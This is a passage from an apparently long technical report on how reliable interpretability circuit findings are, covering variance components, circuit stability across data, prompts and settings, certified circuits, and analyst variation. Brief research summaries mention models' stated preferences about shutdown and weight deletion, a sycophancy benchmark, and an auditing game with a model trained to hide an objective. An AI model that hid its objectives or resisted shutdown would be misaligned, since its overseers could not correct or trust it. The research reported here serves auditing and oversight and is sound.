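The 0.94 in the last row comes from the same data as the 0.38. Treating the method as fixed moves the edge-by-method variance into the numerator, so 0.94 measures how well the researcher could repeat the edges' scores with this method on new data. A developer who always uses EAP-IG to check for changes between versions of a model may need only this number. But if the developer tells an auditor that these edges produce refusals, the relevant number is 0.38 because the claim is about the model.

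Researchers can also fix a facet without meaning to, which Brennan calls the "problem of one". If a study uses only one method, the researcher cannot separate σ²(*em*) from σ²(*e*), so both enter the numerator. In this example, the researcher would estimate an edge variance of 10 instead of 4 and report 0.94. The data would not show that another method would have given quite different scores.

### Where circuits fit the theory less well

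So far, the objects of measurement have been edges. An auditor who wants to compare models, for example to check a claim that refusal depends on fewer edges in one model than in another, would treat the models as the objects and could use the size of each circuit as the score. A high coefficient for the edges of one model doesn't show that the method can tell models apart. Trott's question of whether mechanisms recur across models is also about comparing models. Trott argues that even if researchers ran automated discovery on every new model, they would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of the results. If the auditor has only one model, there is no variance between models, so the ratio is undefined, but the error variance still gives a margin of error for the circuit's size.

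The large number of unimportant edges can make the coefficient misleading. Suppose 400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have a true score of 10 and random error with a standard deviation of 1, while every other edge always scores 0. Across the whole graph, the true-score variance is about 1.22 and the average error variance about 0.012, so the coefficient is 0.99. But if the researcher keeps only the 200 highest-scoring edges, which of the 400 are kept depends only on noise. Two runs would share about 100 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. The scores separate important edges from unimportant ones almost perfectly, but among the important edges alone the coefficient would be 0, because their true scores are all the same. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the coefficient on a shortlist of strong edges, provided they choose the shortlist with separate data.

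Circuit membership is also binary, so the selection step can turn small fluctuations in scores into large differences between circuits, as Méloux and colleagues point out. The theory applies directly to membership if each edge is scored 1 when it is in the circuit and 0 when it is not. In the last example, the correlation between two runs would fall from 0.99 for the scores to 0.50 for membership. When circuits are the same size, this correlation equals Kuncheva's chance-corrected index, so the variance and overlap approaches give the same result. Equal size also makes the dataset and method main effects zero, so the relative and absolute coefficients are equal.

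Most studies of circuits use only a few methods. With three, the usual 95% confidence interval for the variance between methods runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it. The interval is this wide because there are so few methods, so scoring more edges doesn't narrow it.

Estimates can even be negative, although a variance cannot. Here is a small invented example:

| Edge | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean |
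|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard method compares mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. Here they are 42 for edges, 0 for datasets and 2 for the interaction. The interaction also contributes to the edge and dataset mean squares, so the researcher subtracts its mean square from each. The edge component is (42 − 2)/2 = 20, where the divisor 2 is the number of datasets, and the dataset component is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67, where 3 is the number of edges. The dataset estimate is negative because the dataset averages happened to differ by less than the interaction alone would normally produce. Researchers usually set such estimates to zero, but the true component may not be zero.

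More fundamentally, researchers don't draw circuit methods at random from a population. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library of 13 discovery algorithms, ten of which belong to the EAP family. A study that sampled methods from this library would mostly compare close relatives and would probably underestimate σ²(*em*). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* treats direct ablation as its only independent check, because EAP and EAP-IG share the code that assigns scores. The coefficient therefore applies to methods like those in the study, and researchers have to justify which other methods are similar enough to count.

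Datasets raise a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that sentences built from different templates activate different circuits, so templates are not interchangeable samples of one task. A large edge-by-template component may then reflect real differences in how the model processes each template instead of measurement error, and averaging over templates may produce a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them. One solution is to nest prompts within templates and estimate the two components separately. The prompt component shows how much more data would help, and the template component shows how far the model treats the task as a single behaviour.

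### Two G studies of AI measurements

Researchers have applied the theory to other measurements of AI models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) examined prompts that ask models what they prefer, for instance about being shut down or losing their memory of past conversations. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in models, outcomes and prompt formats all at once. Hung tested eight models on 15 outcomes in five prompt formats, or instruments, with five repetitions of each. The main analysis covers five models because the other three gave too few usable answers.

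The object of measurement was each model's profile, meaning how its scores for the 15 outcomes differ from other models' scores. Three components bear on it:

- model by outcome, the part of the profile that stays the same across instruments: 0.0279
- model by instrument by outcome, the part that changes with the instrument: 0.1963
- residual: 0.3279

The share of the first two components combined that changes with the instrument is 87.6%. Noisy estimates could have produced some of that share, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument had no effect. In these simulations, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

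With five instruments and five repetitions each, the generalizability coefficient is 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348. With one instrument and one repetition, it is 0.051. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repetitions each. Repeating one method also achieved little in the invented circuit example.

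The forecast of 38 assumes that new instruments would differ as much as the existing five do. Two of the five were nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99 between their average profiles, so adding more like them would help less than the formula predicts. The models were also a convenience sample that Hung treated as random. The overall coefficient also hides large differences between outcomes. In separate analyses, it was 0.894 for preferences about human oversight. It was 0 for four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, because the estimated model component was negative. A single coefficient for a circuit could likewise hide a few very reliable edges among many unreliable ones.

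The second study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several copies of the model. Gringras then used a G study to examine whether a model's position on a combined safety score would hold if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. The G study covered five models because the sixth had no valid data for one benchmark.

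The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. About 59% of the random variance came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. Expanding the design to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Reasonable changes to the analysis also changed it substantially. It was 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 0.37 with a technique that could include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before exclusions. All three confidence intervals included zero.

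The interval is so wide because the study compares models, so its sample size is five no matter how many questions each model answers. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions should not be based on the combined score, but does not claim that the score's reliability is zero. Anyone who used circuits to rank a handful of models would have the same problem, even with millions of edge scores.

G theory can also break down error measured against an outside standard. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error variance, and the models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. A study that only compared the models' ratings with one another would have missed the errors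 they shared.

### A reliability index that measures something else

CircuitKIT includes an optional "reliability index", but it is not a share of variance. It is for interventions, such as removing the parts of a model that a circuit marks as unimportant, and it combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *R*₁ is the average rank correlation between the component scores from repeated runs, rescaled as (correlation + 1)/2.
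- *R*₂ is the average size of the intervention's effect relative to a baseline.
- *R*₃ is 1 minus the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average size, with negative values set to zero.

The index is their harmonic mean, 3/(1/*R*₁ + 1/*R*₂ + 1/*R*₃), which is low if any one of the three is close to zero. But *R*₁ is rescaled so that a rank correlation of zero, which means no agreement, counts as 0.5. An intervention with no rank agreement would therefore still score 0.69 if *R*₂ were 0.8 and *R*₃ were 0.9. An intervention with a small effect that repeated perfectly, with values of 1, 0.1 and 1, would score only 0.25. An index like this may help someone choose a useful intervention, since users want effects that are both large and consistent. It can't replace a generalizability coefficient, and 0.69 on one scale isn't equivalent to 0.69 on the other.

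Seth and colleagues also provide the standard deviation of the intervention's effect across repeated discoveries, which is closer to an error component. They leave measuring it at scale to future work.

### The missing study of circuits

Nobody appears to have published a full G study of edge scores by early December 2026, although researchers have divided up the variance in circuit size. Mechanistic Validity comes closest in theory. It proposes splitting the error in circuit measurements among prompts, random seeds and training checkpoints, and explains how the remedy would depend on the largest component. For example, using more prompts would help if prompts were the largest source of error, but not if seeds were. The guide does not estimate these components from data. Its companion page, *Measurement-Theoretic Evidence*, lists stability under resampling, variation between seeds and agreement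 between instruments as separate checks.

Méloux and colleagues come closest in practice. They treat an edge's score as a random variable and distinguish variation due to data sampling from variation due to the researcher's choices. They examine these sources mostly one at a time, for example by drawing 100 resampled datasets while keeping the method fixed, or changing the method while keeping the data fixed. This shows that each source matters, but to estimate how the sources interact, a study would have to cross them by running every method on every dataset.

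Such a study would be feasible on a small model. Gradient-based methods need little compute, so most of the compute would go to an independent method such as direct ablation. For GPT-2 small, ablating 32,491 edges on 200 examples from each of ten datasets would take about 65 million runs. For models with around a million edges, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* judged that even one such comparison would take too much compute. In these larger models, researchers would have to estimate the disagreement between methods mostly by comparing closely related ones.

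## How circuits change with the inputs, the wording and the settings

Several groups have measured how circuits change when researchers vary the data, the prompts or the method, mostly one at a time. Méloux and colleagues ran the widest range of tests. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, in Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and in the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks:

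- the indirect object task
- subject–verb agreement, in which the model should follow a singular or plural noun with the matching verb form
- Greater-Than, in which the model reads, for example, that a war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13, and should continue with a number above 32.

Except when they were comparing methods, they found the circuits with EAP-IG.

### One edge on many inputs

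Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, separately for each input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 could easily have an effect of 0.05 on one sentence and 0.15 on another. This variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters on each sentence. EAP's estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean, because its approximation adds noise.

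Averaging over inputs removes much of this variation. With 100 inputs, the uncertainty in an edge's average score would be about 5% for exact scores and 10% or more for EAP. Circuits can still change a lot, because even a 5% error can add or remove an edge whose score is close to the cut-off. Averaging over more inputs would put these edges on the correct side of the cut-off, unless EAP consistently scores an edge too high or too low.

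### New data and new wording

Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits change when the data changes. They made 100 bootstrap samples of the original dataset by drawing inputs at random with repeats allowed, generated fresh datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap samples, 0.790 for the fresh datasets and 0.799 for the paraphrases. They conclude that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts.

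This ordering is odd, since a fresh dataset brings its own sampling noise. The results for each model and task help to explain it:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
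| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
| **Mean of the first five rows** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.80** |

The published averages cover different sets of rows, because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. On the five rows that all three tests share, the bootstrap average falls from 0.56 to 0.43. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small also mean less than they seem to, because the circuit for that task had only one edge, and the Jaccard index of two one-edge circuits can only be 0 or 1.

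The missing task has a larger effect on circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. On the five shared rows, the average error is 0.38 for bootstrap samples, 0.16 for fresh data and 0.15 for paraphrases. The published averages are 0.440, 0.300 and 0.150, which make paraphrasing appear to give much better circuits than fresh data. Nearly all of that difference arises because the paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, where the two Llama circuits' outputs differed from the model's on about three-quarters of inputs.

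The gap between bootstrap samples and fresh data remains. Duplicate inputs should do little to explain it, even though a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original inputs and fills the remaining places with duplicates. If an edge's score has variance σ² across inputs, the difference between its averages on two fresh datasets of *n* inputs has variance 2σ²/*n*. The variance is almost identical for two bootstrap samples of the same *n* inputs, so duplicates should barely change how much circuits vary.

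The error rates suggest another explanation, which is that the original and fresh datasets differed in size or content. For Llama on the indirect object task, circuits from bootstrap samples had an average error of 0.66, compared with 0.15 for circuits from fresh data. But when Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG in a standard configuration on a fixed dataset, the error was 0.65. The other two models' errors in that configuration, 0.69 and 0.11, also match their bootstrap errors. Resampling therefore did not cause the high errors, and the comparison can't show that sampling noise changes circuits more than new wording does.

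Two narrower findings are better supported. Both Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small in every test on the indirect object task, the only task for which every test included all three models. Under bootstrap resampling, only the one-edge circuit reached 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

The averages also hide different patterns of disagreement. For Llama on the indirect object task, the bootstrap average of 0.39 had a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common. The model might have several distinct circuits for the task, with different samples picking out different ones. A few borderline edges could also produce this pattern, especially in a circuit with only about seven edges.

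### New settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and ran seven configurations of the method on each task, varying the estimator, the way of combining scores across inputs and the values that replace an ablated activation. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. For Llama Instruct, the lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the indirect object task, but it never fell below 0.53 on the agreement task.

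The overlap of 0.086 is between a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit that share three edges, and the overlap of 0.071 is between a 9-edge circuit and a 6-edge circuit that share one. These are serious disagreements, but the Jaccard index is also low when one circuit contains the other and is much larger. In the original Llama model, one configuration produced a 448-edge circuit that included all seven edges of the median circuit, and their overlap was only 0.016.

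Configurations often could not be ranked by circuit error. Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, including the two with the lowest overlap. On the indirect object task, circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all had an error of 0.69, which suggests that none of them reproduced much of the behaviour. Some of the lowest overlaps in the study are therefore between circuits that would fail a faithfulness check anyway.

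The overlap of 0.086 also came from changing two settings at once. Here are the relevant Greater-Than circuits, all from EAP-IG:

| Replacement value | Scores summed | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 28 edges (the median circuit) | Not run |
| Activation from the corrupted input | 16 edges, all among the 28 | 10 edges, 3 among the 28 |

Changing only the replacement value gave a smaller version of the same circuit. Also taking the median gave a largely different one. The median might always have this effect, or only when combined with activations from the corrupted input, which would mean that the two settings interact. Only the missing fourth run, using the median with the original replacement value, could distinguish these possibilities.

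Studies that change one factor at a time always have this gap, because they test only the starting specification and those that differ from it in one choice. With seven choices and two options for each, they would cover eight of the 128 possible specifications.

Méloux and colleagues changed several settings together to produce their 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. No method gave consistently similar circuits, but the comparison shows only the total variation, not how much each setting contributed. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once, 42 were in more than half of the circuits. The list of the most frequent edges has four that were in more than 80%, although the accompanying summary gives the number as seven. The most common edge, which runs from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, was in 91.5%.

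In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The important components changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. The strength affects whether the experiment finds components that respond to a slight disturbance or those that matter when little of the input survives. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of strengths, so that readers can see which parts of a circuit depend on the noise strength.

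These estimators all belong to the EAP family, and less closely related methods can produce circuits that overlap even less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which studies how models grade text, compares two gradient-based methods with ACDC on the same ten pairs of prompts. With 200 edges per circuit, the circuits from the two gradient-based methods had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in one model and 0.21 in another. The overlap between ACDC's circuits and those from either gradient-based method was only 0.02 to 0.05. That is still well above chance, but an auditor who switched between the two kinds of method would get an almost entirely different list of edges.

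### A less noisy estimator

If the estimator causes part of the instability, a better one should reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, CEAP moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and calculates the gradient at each one. The two methods then use the gradients differently:

- EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient.
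- CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change during that step, then adds up the results.

The two scores are the same if the activation changes at a steady rate. If it doesn't, EAP-IG can rank edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which works out as follows for two edges over three steps:

| | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
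|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge A changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and edge B changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it ranks A above B. This score is too high because it includes A's large change in the second step, when A had no effect on the output.

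Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a simple sum of separate branches. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of this kind, but later layers transform it in more complicated ways, so the proof does not guarantee correct rankings in a real model.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. For each of Méloux's three tasks, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, depending on the model, the template and the circuit size. They do not report an average gain. CEAP was not consistently more faithful, so the main reason to use it is repeatability. It also cannot remove real differences in an edge's effect between inputs.

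### Splitting the data in half

Stability also depends on the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports split-half results for five models that rate text on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the prompt pairs for each task at random into two halves, found a circuit from the top 100 edges in each half, and repeated this ten times. They used the same number of pairs for every model within a task, between 145 and 189. The average Jaccard indices were:

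| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Response quality | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | – | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Chance overlap was below 0.07 throughout. Averaged over the five tasks, the two Qwen models scored 0.63 and 0.64, while Gemma-3-12B scored 0.45 and Gemma-3-27B scored 0.37. The same procedure and amount of data can therefore give a fairly repeatable circuit in one model and a much less repeatable one in another. A developer can't assume that a reliability figure measured on one model applies to another, even when both perform the same task.

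More data would improve some of these results. With all 500 available pairs of reviews, Gemma-3-12B's overlap rose from 0.22 to 0.47. The researchers propose that Gemma-3-27B has several equivalent routes to the same judgement, and that different halves of the data pick out different routes. Their evidence is that its circuits share many more components than edges, with a Jaccard index for components of about 0.65 on grammar and similarity. But components usually overlap more than edges do, and the split-half test does not show whether the output stays the same when one half's edges are swapped for the other's.

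These results also show that repeatability and faithfulness can have little to do with each other. In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five edges recovered nearly all of the judgement about response quality, but the split-half overlap on that task was only 0.29.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found circuits for each template separately because mixing templates can hide large differences. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written from various templates, and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also found different circuits for different templates in the other combinations of task and model they examined.

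The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing does not necessarily conflict with this. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averages can stay similar even if individual prompts use very different edges. They also left out agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues show the clearest split.

The amount of rewording also matters. The judge-circuit study tested two kinds of paraphrase on three tasks in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The milder kind rewrote the instruction, for example from a question about how acceptable a sentence is to a request to rate it. The new circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.54 to 0.75 with the originals at 200 edges, about the same as circuits from two halves of one dataset. The stronger kind also renamed labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", and overlap fell to between 0.42 and 0.56, so renaming a label can change which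 edges the method selects even when the meaning stays the same to a reader.

An intervention based on the wrong template's circuit can even make a model favour the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues give an example with two agreement prompts, one beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. With the prompt's own circuit, the right form's lead was 0.072. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form led by 0.224. This single pair of prompts shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are.

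Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This goes further than the evidence, since countless templates need not mean countless circuits, and the 30 agreement templates fell into only two main groups. Researchers could eventually cover most templates if new ones keep falling into existing groups, but no practical number of tests would be enough if new groups keep appearing. Nobody has yet shown which is the case for a safety-relevant behaviour such as refusal.

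Training a model differently might give it a single circuit for each task. Wu and colleagues tested this with small code-writing models in which most weights are zero, because earlier research had found that such sparse models have smaller circuits. When the task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was between 0.21 and 0.34 in the sparse models, compared with about 0.37 in the ordinary ones. Circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03 by chance. Making the models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

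### Extreme scores on single inputs

Faithfulness also varies widely between inputs, even for a circuit that does well on average. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a faithfulness score and the ideal value of 1. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 with a larger circuit. A larger circuit should be closer to the full model, so the higher value looks like a serious failure.

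Wu and colleagues argue that most such scores are harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become enormous when the model's effect is close to zero. For instance:

| | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 20 |

These numbers are invented, but the data from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M fit the explanation. Prompts with small effects tended to have the highest unfaithfulness, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger for prompts with large effects. The pattern also appeared when each prompt had its own circuit, so it doesn't come only from averaging over prompts that need different edges.

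Division is only part of the cause. When a prompt has a stronger effect, most of the increase comes from the edges that were already important, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as they do when the effect is weak. Minor edges therefore make up a larger share of a weak effect, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of it. Wu and colleagues call this "selective contribution scaling". They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that a few near-zero denominators don't dominate the result.

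This is sensible for judging a circuit's average performance, but it gives little weight to prompts on which the model is almost undecided, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most. If a model only just refuses a dangerous request, an absolute gap of 0.1 could be the difference between refusing and complying. The auditor should therefore check the absolute gaps on such prompts separately.

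### Certifying edges against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to unstable circuits by keeping only the parts that survive many random changes to the dataset. Their method can be used with any discovery algorithm that ignores the order of the examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
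3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit contains only the included edges.

Random deletion leads to a guarantee through a short argument. Suppose someone replaces *r* of the examples. In any one run, the chance of deleting all *r* of them is *p* to the power *r*, and in that case the replacement makes no difference. The replacement can therefore change the share of runs that select an edge by at most 1 − *p*^*r*. An edge that started above τ will stay above one half provided that

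*r* ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, *r* can be up to 9. An edge selected in more than 90% of runs would still be selected in more than 53% after any nine examples are replaced. The same limit applies to adding or removing examples. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the true shares are estimated from 1,000 runs.

Anani and colleagues promise that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof shows only that most runs would still select each included edge and leave out each excluded one. The final list of edges could still change. If someone edited the dataset and repeated the whole procedure, the share of runs selecting an edge could fall from 91% to 55%, and the method would drop that edge for missing the 90% threshold. An edge on which the method had abstained could also enter the circuit.

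The strongest guarantees require deleting nearly all the prompts in each run. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and set the deletion probability *p* to 0.99, which gives a guarantee against 50 edits. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would have none unless the procedure draws again. An edge can therefore appear in 90% of runs only if almost every prompt selects it on its own. The resulting circuit consists of edges that the individual prompts share, which helps explain why it is small. It needed 1% of the model's edges to match the full model's accuracy, compared with 4% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the indirect object task, it needed 13%, compared with 30% for EAP-IG.

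Anani and colleagues also tested whether the procedure finds similar circuits when the random deletions change. They ran it 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object in an image classifier. Any two circuits for the same kind of object had a Jaccard index above 0.95, even for the ten least stable kinds, and the average was 0.973. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when changing the data or the method, but every run by Anani and colleagues used the same images and settings. With 1,000 deletions per run, the estimated selection rate of a component near the 95% threshold has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points, so very high overlap should be expected.

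The guarantee doesn't cover several kinds of change. Paraphrasing all 100 prompts would count as up to 100 edits, but Anani and colleagues certify at most 59 for their language tasks. The guarantee also applies only to changes in the dataset, not to a different metric, estimator or type of ablation. If EAP-IG overrates an edge on every prompt, deleting prompts won't reveal the mistake. Anani and colleagues also tested some larger changes without a guarantee. When they looked for circuits again using unusual images of the same objects, certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did.

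A certificate for nine edits would show the developer who monitors 400 refusal edges that the choice of a few prompts did not determine which edges to monitor, but it would not cover an attacker who phrases every request in a new style.

### What a seed controls

Anani and colleagues describe their 40 runs as using different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and researchers use it to control very different things. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, also report stability across seeds. They looked for circuits that help models choose between living and non-living nouns, as in "The bridge was inspected by the". Each of their three seeds selected a new set of prompts, and the circuits found with different seeds had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models. Their test therefore covers variation in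 the data, which the 40 runs on fixed images do not. But all the prompts followed one template, and the main analysis used only those on which the model clearly succeeded, so high overlap was more likely than with more varied prompts.

| What the seed changes | Example | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Punzo and colleagues' three sets | The circuit doesn't depend on which prompts of this kind the researcher drew |
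| The random deletions | Anani and colleagues' 40 runs | The procedure used enough deletions |
| The order of the search | The order in which ACDC visits edges | The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary path through the graph |
| The starting point of a mask | Methods that learn a number for each edge to decide whether to keep it | The learning process settles on the same circuit each time |
| The training of the model | The nine training runs of each Pythia model in Trott's study | Separately trained networks develop the same mechanism |

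Changing the training seed produces a new model, so two circuits may differ because the models do, even if the discovery method makes no errors. In the other four cases the model stays the same, so any disagreement between circuits comes from how researchers looked for them.

Some methods, including EAP-IG, don't use a random seed once the researcher has chosen the data, so finding the same circuit under ten different seeds would be no evidence that it is stable.

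## How conclusions change between analysts

Two researchers can study the same model with the same software and report different findings because they choose different settings. Analyst variation is disagreement between competent people who make different but defensible choices. It doesn't include coding errors or careless work, so checking the analysts' competence won't remove it.

An auditor usually acts on a statement about the model, such as "a few components in the late layers produce this behaviour", rather than on a list of edges. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the statements vary separately from how much the edges vary.

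### Many teams or many specifications

There are two ways to study analyst variation. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* describes the many-analysts study, in which several teams get the same data and question and each chooses its own approach. A multiverse analysis needs only one team, which lists the defensible options for each analytic choice and runs the combinations.

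In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the estimates from the teams' 1,253 statistical models, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

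Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 decisions the teams had made. Choices of research design accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. In a simulated multiverse of 2,304 models, 23 decisions accounted for just over 16%. Real teams apparently differ in many small ways that researchers don't think to list, so a multiverse may understate how much analysts disagree. Teams also interpreted their results differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

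Analysts don't always disagree this much. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses and the opposite one in 2%. The other 24% showed no effect or were inconclusive.

Nobody appears to have published a many-analysts study of interpretability by early December 2026. A few projects come close:

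- *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) covers a competition in finding circuits, with common metrics for scoring the entries. The scores show which methods did well, but not whether the entrants would have described the model in the same way.
- *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests whether an AI system can reproduce six circuit analyses by human researchers. Each comparison has only one human analysis.
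- In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams examined a model that had been trained to hide an objective. Three of the four teams found it, as *AuditBench* (2026) recounts. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have, so the teams differed in access as well as in judgement.

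### A multiverse of circuits

The most direct evidence on circuits comes from a multiverse analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied the indirect object task in GPT-2 small with the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale published the plan before the main run and took every option from an existing implementation. The plan had seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
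|---|---|
| Discovery objective, the quantity used to score edges | 7 |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Corruption | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablations never use the corrupted sentences, so only the other five combine with the four corruptions. This gives 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 18,480 specifications in total. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the library. Mahale did not fix the error, since the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 specifications remained. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and no circuit met the threshold in the other 8,279.

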